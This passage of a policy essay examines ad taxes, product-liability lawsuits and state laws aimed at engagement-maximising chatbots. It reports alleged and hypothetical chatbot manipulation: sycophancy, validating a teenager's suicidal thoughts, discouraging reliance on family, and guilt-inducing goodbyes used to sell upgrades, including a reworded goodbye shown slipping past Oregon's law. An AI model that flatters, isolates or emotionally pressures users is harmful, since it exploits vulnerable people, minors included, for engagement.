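Acemoglu has also helped to build a formal case for such taxes, in a model separate from the one about glossy products. In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025), a platform mixes entertainment with ads for a product that suits a share q of users. An ad makes a good impression with probability φ₁ on a user whom the product suits, and with a lower probability φ₀ on a user whom it doesn't. Sophisticated users know φ₀, but naive users think that misleading impressions are rarer than they are. After a good impression, a user believes that the product suits her with probability

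π = φ₁q / (φ₁q + φ(1 − q))

where φ is the rate of misleading impressions that she believes in.

Suppose that q is 50%, φ₁ is 80% and φ₀ is 40%. After a good impression, a sophisticated user is 67% confident that the product suits her, while a naive user who puts φ at 10% is 89% confident. Some ads make a bad impression and lower confidence. Averaged over both outcomes, sophisticated users' confidence stays at 50%, but naive users' confidence rises to 61%.

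In the model, purchases rise linearly with confidence, so ads do not increase average sales to sophisticated users, and the advertiser pays the platform only for the mistakes of naive ones. The higher demand also lets the advertiser raise its price, for sophisticated users too. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem, because naive users overvalue ads and so have less reason to leave a platform that shows many of them.

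Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a flat tax on ad revenue improves welfare if the rate is high enough, because it pushes the platform towards subscriptions. They do not calculate how high the rate must be, so their result does not support 50% in particular, and they prove nothing about a low rate such as Maryland's. Because ads also carry useful information, the best policy in the model combines subsidies with a tax that starts only above a certain quantity of ads.

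The model holds fixed the content and the time people spend on the platform. It can therefore show why ads might mislead users, but not whether a tax would make a chatbot do less to keep users talking. It also assumes that subscriptions are harmless. Acemoglu and colleagues say that the model suits search less well, because people who search care mainly about their question, and many people use ChatGPT in the same way.

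### Evidence that users prefer ads to fees

*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its experiment, 1,810 American Facebook users installed a browser extension. The extension hid 82% of the ads for some users, whose time on Facebook rose by only 6% over six weeks. For others, it replaced targeted ads with ads meant for other people, and they spent 13% less time there in the long run. Users seem to mind ads very little, though they seem to mind irrelevant ones more.

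The researchers then simulated other ways of funding the platform. Advertising earned about as much profit as subscriptions and left users better off, because people react much more strongly to a price than to ads. When the simulated platform offered both, only about 17% of users chose to pay.

The two papers differ mainly in whether they treat users' choices as a reliable measure of harm. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues infer how much ads harm users from how users behave, so their method would miss harm that users don't notice, which is the kind the other model is about. They also hold the quality of content constant, although one worry about ad-funded chatbots is that advertising will change what the chatbot says. Their experiment is still the better evidence on what people would lose if a tax led companies to replace free services with paid ones.

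### Who would pay, and what companies would do instead

If a company could pass all of a 50% tax on to advertisers, they would pay 6 cents a message, the company would keep 3 cents, and its reward for clinginess would not change. The Tax Foundation's *Maryland's Digital Advertising Tax Is Unworkably Vague* warned that advertisers in the state might bear the cost. OpenAI is unlikely to be able to pass on the full tax for ChatGPT, because it sells ads by auction and advertisers won't bid more than an ad is worth to them.

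The more of the tax the company absorbs, the greater the threat to free access. At 70%, the hypothetical chatbot loses money on every ad-funded message, including the ordinary bot's 500 messages a month. The company would limit or close the free version rather than make it calmer.

A digital advertising tax creates trade problems mainly for countries other than the United States. Acemoglu and Johnson want democracies to adopt the tax together and expect it to fall mostly on American companies, but the United States could treat the tax as discrimination and respond with tariffs. Within the United States, the Internet Tax Freedom Act restricts the states but not Congress, and Romer sees no constitutional obstacle to a federal tax.

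Companies could also switch to revenue that the tax does not cover, so the tax, like a ban on paid influence, would have to include sales commissions. Subscriptions are harder to deal with because both proposals deliberately exempt them. An advertising tax would not apply to the extra $25 that the invented company earns when a clingier bot keeps a subscriber longer.

None of the taxes described here applies to engagement itself or singles out chatbots. A legislature could adapt the idea of taxing only above a threshold by charging the invented company 2 cents for each message beyond 500 per user per month. The ordinary bot would still earn $10 a month, and the clingier one would gain nothing from its extra 100 messages. But the company would also pay the tax when a student sent 600 messages before an exam, and it would have to count every user's messages for the tax office.

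## Lawsuits over addictive and harmful design

A company loses a lawsuit only if someone proves that it broke the law or caused harm, whereas it owes an advertising tax however it treats its users. Thousands of people have sued social media companies over addictive design, and the first of their cases went to a jury in 2026. Similar suits against chatbot companies are at an earlier stage.

### How a court examines a design decision

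People who sue chatbot companies usually combine claims of negligence, design defect and failure to warn, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula: skipping a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of injury without it and L the size of the injury. If $1 million of testing would remove a one-in-ten chance of a $20 million injury, a company that skips the testing is negligent, because the expected injury is $2 million. Juries rarely do this calculation, but it explains why they want to see internal documents that show how likely the company thought an injury was. A company might argue that B should include the engagement revenue it would lose, but if a court agreed, manipulative designs would become easier to defend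 the more profitable they were.

A design defect claim concerns the product more than the company's conduct. California courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. The second test usually compares the design with a safer one the company could have used. Liability can be strict, meaning the plaintiff need not prove that the company was careless but must still prove that the defect injured her.

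A failure-to-warn claim applies when a company doesn't tell users about a danger that it knows, or should know, they don't recognise. This claim probably does the least to change incentives, because the company can often answer it by adding a warning without changing the design.

Before trial, each side can demand documents from the other, a process called discovery. The states that sued Meta relied heavily on internal research obtained through discovery, according to the privacy group EPIC. Discovery could also reveal the A/B test results and testers' warnings that chatbot companies keep private.

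### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

The first addictive-design case to reach a verdict concerned Kaley, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. She said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial in Los Angeles.

National Law Review's *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube*, a press release from the plaintiff's side, lists some of the evidence. Internal documents showed that Meta estimated in 2015 that more than 4 million Instagram users were under 13, about 30% of all American 10- to 12-year-olds. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, accepted that its advertising revenue depends on engagement, and said that 16 hours of use a day by a teenager could be "problematic" but should not count as clinical addiction. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark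 Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* adds that, in internal documents, executives discussed the products' addictive effects on children.

On 25 March 2026, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users (Schulze and Leib, *Jury decides YouTube, Meta should pay $6 million in damages*, 2026). It awarded the plaintiff, Kaley, $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. Meta owes 70% of the total. The jurors split 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on damages, according to the Daily Journal. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

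Kaley's $6 million award is small for companies of this size, but the case was a test for many others. The Washington Times (2026) counted more than 1,600 plaintiffs in the same California proceeding and more than 2,300 cases in federal court. If 1,600 plaintiffs each won as much as Kaley, the companies would owe $9.6 billion.

The second Los Angeles test trial produced no verdict. Meta settled during jury selection (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap settled after the trial began (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)). Settlements compensate people sooner, but they leave the legal theory behind thousands of claims resting largely on one contested verdict.

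### What the states won

New Mexico won the first jury verdict against Meta over child safety. The company owes $375 million in civil penalties there. In August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered it to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment, because its platforms had contributed significantly to a mental health crisis among the state's young people. He refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms because such changes might conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for other people's content. Meta said it would appeal (The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026)).

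Later that month Meta went on trial in Oakland against four other states. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified that the company had surveyed how often users experienced harm but instead published figures on violations of its content rules, which he said created "a false impression of safety" (OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026)). In the second week, Meta settled with nearly all the states for up to $17.1 billion over ten years, without admitting wrongdoing. The four states had been seeking roughly $200 billion (Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026)).

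The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) calculates that Meta will pay about ten days' profit a year under the settlement. The advocacy group objects that Meta will still sell young people's attention to advertisers, so it still has a reason to build compulsive features.

That objection is largely right, but one term of the settlement does reduce Meta's reward for keeping teenagers online. Teenagers get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined unless a parent lifts the limit, so a feature that would keep them scrolling for a third hour usually earns Meta nothing. Within the two hours, the incentive is unchanged. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) cites a Stanford researcher's point that infinite scroll remains. The limit also depends on Meta, which sells teenagers' attention, correctly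 identifying which users are teenagers.

About $5 billion of the settlement is due only if Meta's rivals accept similar restrictions and payments. The daily limit would then fall to one hour, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. The argument is self-serving, but Akerlof and Shiller also make the point that one company's restraint changes little if competitors can exploit the same weakness.

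The national settlement does less about chatbots than New Mexico's attorney general wanted. He told Fortune that his state had secured a direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors, and that he had hoped the other states would get the same.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot modelled on a television character, and that the company had designed its product to make children attached to it. The company asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies.

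On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product, but only for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, not those about the ideas or expressions in it. She allowed claims for design defect, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

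A trial judge's early ruling does not bind other courts, and Conway left the speech question open, so the website AI Standard of Care goes too far when it describes the decision as establishing that chatbots can be products. Her distinction between the app and its expression is also hard to apply to chatbots, which manipulate mostly through words. Poor age checks are plainly a feature of the app, but a message like "Please don't leave, I need you!" is an expression that may result from a decision about training, which is part of the design.

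In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no higher court will resolve the question in her case. AI Productivity notes that a settlement sets no precedent.

### Raine v. OpenAI

On 26 August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over their son's suicide (Ruggeri, 2025, *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens*). They allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but that the company never ended a conversation.

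Adam's parents blame the design of GPT-4o, alleging that its memory, simulated empathy and constant agreement served to maximise engagement. They also allege that OpenAI moved the model's launch up to May 2024 to beat a Google announcement, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. If they can prove this, it will be evidence that competition made the product more dangerous. Adam died two weeks before the sycophantic update of April 2025, so their case has to rest on earlier decisions.

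*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs claim strict liability, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court in November 2025. It said Adam had shown signs of suicidal thinking for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which require parental consent for minors and forbid users from bypassing its safeguards. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT exactly as OpenAI had programmed it to work.

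At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the Raine case and about a dozen others to proceed together (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). The plaintiffs' motion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), describes the deaths of five people aged 16 to 48. Three of the five were adults, whom a rule protecting only children would not cover. The family of one of the adults, 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, alleges that ChatGPT answered his final messages with praise and an affectionate goodbye.

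The cases were still pending in October 2026, when another four people sued in San Francisco. On the same day, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI. Florida had already sued in June. The states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety. They also allege that it used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to increase engagement and make users dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

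### Dependence as a product defect

The families of people who died can point to an obvious injury, but the legal scholar Gordon-Tapiero, in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, wants product liability to extend beyond such cases. She accepts that companions give users friendship and emotional support. But she told TechRadar that courts may eventually have to consider whether emotional dependence, addiction and manipulation are product defects, though companies would call them unfortunate side effects. *Addictive by Design* (Steigman, 2026) summarises her view that voluntary safety features are often inadequate, and that liability can protect users without giving up the technology's benefits.

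Her approach lets judges apply existing law without waiting for a legislature. Under the risk–benefit test, a user suing an app that guilt-trips people when they leave could point to Flourish, the wellness app that never did so in 200 goodbyes, to show that a safer design is feasible.

It is harder to say when attachment becomes a defect. Users want a companion they can grow fond of, so a court that treated all attachment as harmful would be treating the whole product as defective. A narrower rule would cover only features that deepen dependence without making the companion better at what users want from it. That would include guilt-inducing goodbyes, but probably not a memory of the user's last conversation.

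Congress could decide by statute whether AI systems are products. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, in which "AI" stands for "Aligning Incentives". The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. It would also restrict companies' use of contract terms to escape liability. AI Standard of Care lists the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' association, among the bill's supporters and describes its passage as uncertain.

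Under the bill, plaintiffs would not have to argue that a chatbot is a product, but they would still have to prove that its design was defective and that the defect injured them.

### Causation and misuse

Depression and suicide have many causes, and a company can usually find some in a plaintiff's life besides its product. But courts don't require the product to be the only cause. The jury in Kaley's case had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm.

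Causation may be easier to prove in chatbot cases than in social media cases. A feed shows a teenager thousands of posts by strangers, while a chatbot leaves a transcript of what it told her and how she responded. But the transcript cannot show what would have happened if the chatbot had been better designed or if she had never used one. A person in despair may talk to ChatGPT at length because he is already ill.

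In *The Six Harms Doctrine*, Mobley proposes making emotional harm easier to prove by defining categories of it and measuring them with validated clinical tests. In response to the defence that users know they are talking to a machine and accept the risk, he argues that people become attached despite knowing this. His argument is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that an AI label did not weaken the influence of flattery.

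The defence of misuse raises a similar problem. Tech Policy Press points out that manufacturers must make products reasonably safe for foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, and compares a disclaimer to a carmaker's announcement that its brakes sometimes fail. A company should not be liable for every bizarre use of its product, and users who deliberately evade its safeguards bear some responsibility, but it is foreseeable that a teenager will tell a popular chatbot he wants to die. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning.

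Juries can also divide the blame and reduce the award to match. A lawyer quoted by Crowell & Moring said he was watching how they would divide it between AI companies and users, because nobody has tested this.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 protects a company from liability for "information provided by another information content provider". Kaley's lawyers therefore based their case on features the companies had built themselves, such as autoplay, rather than on the posts she had seen. Meta and YouTube argue that features cannot harm anyone without content, and the courts hearing their appeals may reject the distinction between the two.

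OpenAI has also invoked Section 230, but the law seems a poor fit for a chatbot. OpenAI's model, not another user, generated the replies that Adam Raine received. The model learned from other people's writing, but that does not make those people the authors of its replies. A company would have a better claim to protection when its chatbot quotes a web page.

The First Amendment is the more serious obstacle to these lawsuits. Even if a chatbot has no right to speak, its maker may have a right to decide how it responds, and users have a right to receive information. A company that has to pay damages whenever a conversation goes badly may make its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide, medicine or abuse, even with people who would benefit.

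Courts can reduce that danger by concentrating on how a company designed and tested its model. A jury can decide whether OpenAI cut short its safety tests, a question about conduct, without deciding which opinions a chatbot may express. The remedy also matters because damages let the company choose a safer design, while an order to change an algorithm puts the judge in the role of an editor, which Biedscheid wanted to avoid.

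Settlements avoid the constitutional question. Calvert reports that some critics of Meta's agreement say the government could never have imposed some of its terms by law. Meta's consent made those terms possible, but a legislature could not simply copy them into a statute for every company.

### When damages make a design unprofitable

Suppose a design feature earns a company an extra $50 million and causes 20 serious injuries. If one injury in four leads to a payment of $5 million, the company pays $25 million and still gains $25 million. Valued at $5 million each, the injuries total $100 million, twice what the feature earns.

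If a feature injures N people, a share p of those injuries lead to payment, and each payment is D dollars, the company expects to pay p × N × D. The feature stops being profitable once p exceeds 50%. The table shows how the result changes with the details.

| Circumstances | Company pays | Gain or loss from the feature |
|---|---|---|
| One injury in four leads to $5 million | $25 million | +$25 million |
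| One in two leads to $5 million | $50 million | 0 |
| One in four, plus equal punitive damages | $50 million | 0 |
| One in four, plus triple punitive damages | $100 million | –$50 million |
| One in four; insurer pays 80%, premium unchanged | $5 million | +$45 million |
| One in four; insurer pays 80%, premium rises to match | $25 million | +$25 million |

Many injuries never lead to a payment, because families don't connect them with the product, cannot afford years of litigation or lack the evidence. Access to chat records and test results would raise the share that do. Punitive damages can make up for a low share. For the company to bear the full cost of the harm, total damages must equal the compensation divided by the share of injuries that lead to payment. If one injury in four leads to payment, punitive damages must be three times the compensation. Kaley's jury awarded punitive damages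 equal to the compensation. If only one injury in 20 leads to payment, the required ratio is 19 to 1, and the US Supreme Court has said that ratios of ten or more will rarely be constitutional.

Insurance weakens deterrence when the premium doesn't depend on the product's design. An insurer that examines the product and charges for the risk restores the incentive to make it safer, and may require better safeguards before offering cover. Insurance doesn't weaken the deterrent effect of punitive damages in states, such as California, that don't allow companies to insure against them.

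Lawsuits also deter a company less if it may be unable to pay damages. Koebler reported from Character.AI's court filings that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, nine months after it agreed to settle with the families. The threat of a $25 million judgment does little to restrain a start-up that expects either to become very valuable or to run out of money.

Even when damages are high enough, the company may prevent most of the injuries without ending the manipulation. Suppose that for $5 million it can add a filter that recognises users in crisis and prevents 16 of the 20 injuries. Its expected liability falls to $5 million, and the feature now brings in $40 million after both costs. The filter is well worth having, but the chatbot still flatters everyone else, and the feature earns more than before.

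Manipulation that harms each user only slightly rarely leads to a lawsuit. If the same feature cost 5 million users $20 each in subscriptions they would otherwise have cancelled, the total harm would again be $100 million, but few of them would hire a lawyer to recover $20. Users could combine their claims in a class action, but many companies' terms forbid this, and a court may find that the feature affected each user differently. Negligence law also offers little compensation for a wasted evening or a quarrel that a flattering chatbot made worse. California, Oregon and Washington have given users of companion chatbots a statutory right to sue, which may fill part of this gap.

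State attorneys general are better placed to address small, widespread harms because they can seek civil penalties without proving what happened to each user. A penalty of $10 for each of the 5 million users would cancel the $50 million gain. New Mexico's $375 million in penalties came to roughly $180 for every resident of the state. However, in the new state suits against OpenAI, the states mainly accuse it of misleading people about safety, and a company can reduce the risk of that charge by promising less, without changing how its chatbot behaves.

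## California, Oregon and Washington: laws that list forbidden engagement techniques

Negligence law offers little to a user who loses an evening because a chatbot begged her to stay. Statutes in California, Oregon and Washington address this problem more directly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) came first and has been in force since January 2026. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) followed in March 2026 and take effect on 1 January 2027. The two newer laws name particular techniques for keeping minors engaged and require companies to take reasonable measures against them.

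### Which chatbots, and which users

California's SB 243 covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Washington's definition is nearly the same. Both definitions depend on what the chatbot can do, so a company cannot avoid either law by marketing its chatbot as an assistant. California exempts bots "used only for" purposes such as customer service or research. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, conclude that the law therefore appears to apply to ChatGPT, which people also use for other things.

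Oregon's definition is narrower. It covers a product only if the company designed it to simulate a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Because the statute joins these three features with "and", a company whose chatbot never raises an emotional topic first could argue that the law doesn't apply, however attached its users become.

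The laws differ in other ways that affect how much a company has to do.

| | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rules for minors apply | The company knows the user is a minor | It knows or has reason to believe so | It knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors |
| Telling users they are talking to AI | If a reasonable person would think it human | If a reasonable person would think it human | Always, at the start and every three hours |
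| Reminders for minors | Every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | Every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | Every hour, with no mention of a break |
| Engagement techniques restricted for minors | None | Rewards, distress at goodbye | Eight listed techniques, and others like them |
| Yearly count of crisis referrals | To a state office, from July 2027 | On a public website | On the company's website and in its app |
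| What a user can win | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages, which a court may triple |

All three laws also require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and the yearly reports cover those protocols. Companies do not have to include retention, session length or A/B tests in the reports, so the reports will not show whether a company profits from the conduct that Oregon and Washington restrict.

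The rule about knowledge of age matters because the strictest duties apply only to minors. Under SB 243, a company that never asks how old its users are has fewer duties than one that does. In *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck (2026) interprets Oregon's wording as probably requiring companies to act on signals of age in a user's behaviour. A mention of ninth-grade homework might count as such a signal.

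California has since dealt with this weakness in a second law, *Senate Bill No. 1119* (California Legislature, 2026). The governor signed it in September, and it is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Companies must now either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). A company that finds age checks expensive or intrusive may choose to protect everyone, which would help adults too.

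SB 1119 also limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Like the daily limit in Meta's settlement, the time limit removes companies' incentive to keep teenagers talking past the limit.

### The forbidden techniques

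Washington requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", which cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The statute gives eight examples:

1. prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
2. excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
3. imitating a romantic partner
4. simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete the account
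5. promoting isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
6. encouraging minors to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
7. discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often
8. soliciting gifts, in-app purchases or other spending framed as necessary to keep the relationship

The first and last items are the most closely tied to the company's revenue. Washington's first item covers a notification that reads "I miss you, come and talk", which is meant to raise retention, the measure Chai cared about most. A notification announcing new characters would probably be allowed.

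Under the last item, a company may still sell a teenager a voice feature, but its chatbot may not tell her that their friendship depends on buying it. The rule is harder to apply to an app that charges for longer memory. If the chatbot tells her it will forget her unless she upgrades, it is describing the product accurately, and the purchase does preserve the relationship. Washington's wording seems to forbid the pitch anyway, though the company could still sell the feature with a plain price list.

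The word "including" introduces the list, so an unlisted technique can still break the law if it prolongs an emotional relationship. This makes the law harder to evade but somewhat less clear.

Oregon restricts less. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from answering a minor's goodbye with unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, or from otherwise trying to arouse guilt or sympathy. The same rule applies when she wants to use the app less or delete her account. (A separate clause bars material misrepresentations about what the chatbot is and can do.)

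Oregon's other engagement clause applies to "a system of rewards or affirmations", on a variable schedule or otherwise, whose purpose is to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time a minor spends with the companion. A variable schedule gives rewards unpredictably, as a slot machine does. The clause could also cover streaks, badges and praise. It is the closest either state comes to regulating engagement optimisation itself.

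Its weakness is the word "purpose". Washington's clause on praise is similarly limited to praise "designed" to foster attachment or prolong use. OpenAI, for example, could respond that nobody designed the April 2025 update of GPT-4o to flatter users. A company that scores replies by whether the user sends another message, as Chai did, would find that defence much harder to make. The clauses on distress at goodbye are easier to enforce because a message that simulates loneliness violates them whatever the company intended.

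An early draft of California's SB 243 included a broader rule than either. The draft, which the bill-tracking site LegiPlex reproduces, required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users of any age at unpredictable intervals "or from encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The legislature removed the clause. The trade group TechNet still opposed the final bill, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support over what it called "industry-friendly exemptions", according to a news report on ArcaMax.

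The deleted clause would have addressed the incentive more directly, but it was too broad as written, because a maths tutor that encourages a student to try one more problem also encourages increased usage.

### One goodbye, sent to a 15-year-old and to an adult

Suppose a user tells her companion app she is going to bed, and it answers, "Already? I get so lonely when you're gone. With the Gold plan I'd never have to lose you."

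The user is 15. She never entered a date of birth, but last week she told the companion that she had just started ninth grade. SB 243 contains nothing against the message. If the company knows her age, it has to tell her that she is talking to AI and remind her every three hours to take a break. (The company would also have to check its conduct against SB 1119's separate chapter on children.)

In Oregon, the sentence about loneliness exactly fits the goodbye clause, and her remark about ninth grade arguably gives the company reason to believe she is a minor. In Washington, the message falls under the fourth item and probably the eighth, but that list applies only if the company knows she is a minor or the app is directed to minors. The company's servers hold her remark, though perhaps no employee has read it, and HB 2225 does not settle whether storing it counts as knowledge.

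One bad message may not be enough to break the law in either state, since the duty is to take reasonable measures. A company that never tested its goodbye messages lacks the respectable defence it would have if it had tested them and filtered out the manipulative ones but missed this one.

If the user is 30, none of the three laws' engagement rules protects her. The same message is lawful under all of them as long as she gets whatever notice the state requires that her companion is software, which she probably already knows. Adults hold about nine in ten of the Character.AI accounts whose sale the state attorneys general oppose. If that proportion is typical, a company can obey the engagement rules and still use the tactic on most of its users.

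A small rewrite would also help it with the teenager. "Before you go, there's something I've been wanting to tell you" expresses no distress and asks for no sympathy, so it seems to fall outside Oregon's goodbye clause. Washington's law might cover it as a statement that discourages breaks, or under the open wording at the start of its list. Judging by the farewell experiments, Oregon's clause covers pleading, which may not pay anyway, but not the tactic that looks most profitable.

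### What $1,000 per violation changes

A private right of action lets a person sue under a statute without waiting for a regulator. In California and Oregon, she has to show an injury, but she can then claim $1,000 for each violation even if her actual loss was $10. Both states also provide for attorney's fees, which gives lawyers a reason to take small cases.

With fixed sums, what a company owes grows with the number of people it treats unlawfully, rather than the number who can prove serious harm, as with ordinary damages. If a company's app sends one forbidden goodbye to each of 10,000 teenagers in Oregon, and each can show some injury, the company owes $10 million, even if none of them needed medical care.

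Let g be what a tactic earns per user, k the number of violations per user, and p the share of users who sue and win. The tactic stops paying when

p × k × $1,000 > g

The hypothetical advertising business gains $20 per user from a clingier bot. If it commits one violation per user, that gain disappears when one user in 50 wins a claim. In the invented example of a feature that caused serious injuries, the share that had to win was one in two.

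The result depends heavily on k. Oregon's law does not define a "violation", and Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns that claims could therefore accumulate with each instance. If every goodbye counts as a violation and a user says one each night for ten months, the company owes her $300,000, and it loses its gain if one user in 15,000 wins such a claim. A judge may well resist a figure so far out of proportion to the harm. If the violation is instead the company's single failure to take reasonable measures, the company again owes $1,000 per user.

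The injury requirement will stop many claims. A teenager who bought the Gold plan after a manipulative goodbye has lost money, but if she only stayed for another minute and a half, she has lost very little and a court may say she has no case.

Washington sets no fixed damages. A violation of HB 2225 counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which allows a court to triple the user's actual damages. For a $10 purchase, that is $30 plus legal fees. Gluck suggests that fixed damages may create stronger incentives, and this example supports that. Washington has the longer list of forbidden techniques but gives users less reason to sue, so enforcement will depend heavily on whether its attorney general brings cases.

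*Oregon SB 1546*, by the law firm Baker Botts, tells companies that the right to sue moves them from "monitor and respond" to "prevent or pay". It also advises them to check whether their insurance covers such claims. Coverage could relieve some of the pressure that the right to sue creates.

### Federal pressure and the courts

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts almost 100 chatbot bills introduced in more than 30 states in 2026, 16 of which had become law by the end of July. Ten of the new laws have provisions specifically for minors. Oregon's and Washington's are among them. SB 243 dates from 2025, and SB 1119 came after the count.

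Federal policy, as well as moral concern, helps explain the emphasis on minors. A White House executive order discourages states from passing onerous AI laws but exempts "child safety protections", and JCOTS says that several states focused on minors for this reason. JCOTS found documented emotional harm among both adults and minors, and recommends that Virginia protect all users from extreme harms.

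An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Federal law pre-empts, or overrides, state law when Congress provides for it or when a company cannot obey both, and Congress has not passed a statute that overrides these three laws. If Congress ever does, rules for adults look more likely to be overridden than rules for children, because the exemption shows that state rules for children are more politically acceptable.

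No court appears to have ruled on the engagement clauses, which are not yet in force. A First Amendment challenge is likely because the clauses restrict what a chatbot tells its users. Gluck raises this concern about Oregon's law. The California and Washington laws include severability clauses, which let the rest of a law survive if a court strikes down one part, but Oregon's law does not.

### Objections about vagueness and scope

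Companies complain that they cannot tell what Washington's law forbids. Pinto and Nalaschi (2026), in *Washington Legislature Passes Consumer-Facing Interactive AI Bill with Private Right of Action*, warn businesses about its "ambiguous and undefined terms". For example, Gluck notes that the law applies to chatbots "directed to minors" but neither defines the phrase nor lets an agency clarify it. "Excessive" praise is also unclear, since the term might cover a tutor that is merely kind as well as one that calls every wrong answer a brilliant attempt.

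Some of this vagueness is needed to stop companies from easily evading the list. Oregon's goodbye clause is more precise, and a company may be able to get around it by rewriting one sentence. But a company facing lawsuits over unclear words may also remove harmless warmth from its product, or close its service to teenagers. A legislature could reduce that risk by authorising an agency to publish examples, which Washington's legislature did not do.

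One objection is that laws written for companion chatbots will also cover other products. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* finds that neither new law clearly separates companions from customer-service bots, and Gluck thinks the California and Washington definitions may cover tutors and assistants. The best answer comes from JCOTS, which concludes that the distinction between companions and chatbots that people happen to use for companionship is not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the same technology and design features. For example, Adam Raine confided in ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not sell as a companion. A ban on simulated loneliness would have little effect on a bot that only tracks parcels, although the bot may have to display notices that serve no purpose.

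Critics also complain about cost. In an April letter published by the California Chamber of Commerce, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), business groups called the bill a step in the right direction but opposed it unless the legislature amended it. A California Assembly committee analysis records TechNet's worry about overlap with SB 243 and a start-up group's argument that the costs would fall disproportionately on small companies. OpenAI supported the bill. Its support may be partly strategic, because a large company can afford age checks more easily than a small one. OpenAI may also simply prefer restraint when its rivals have to show it too.

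### The relationship and its economics

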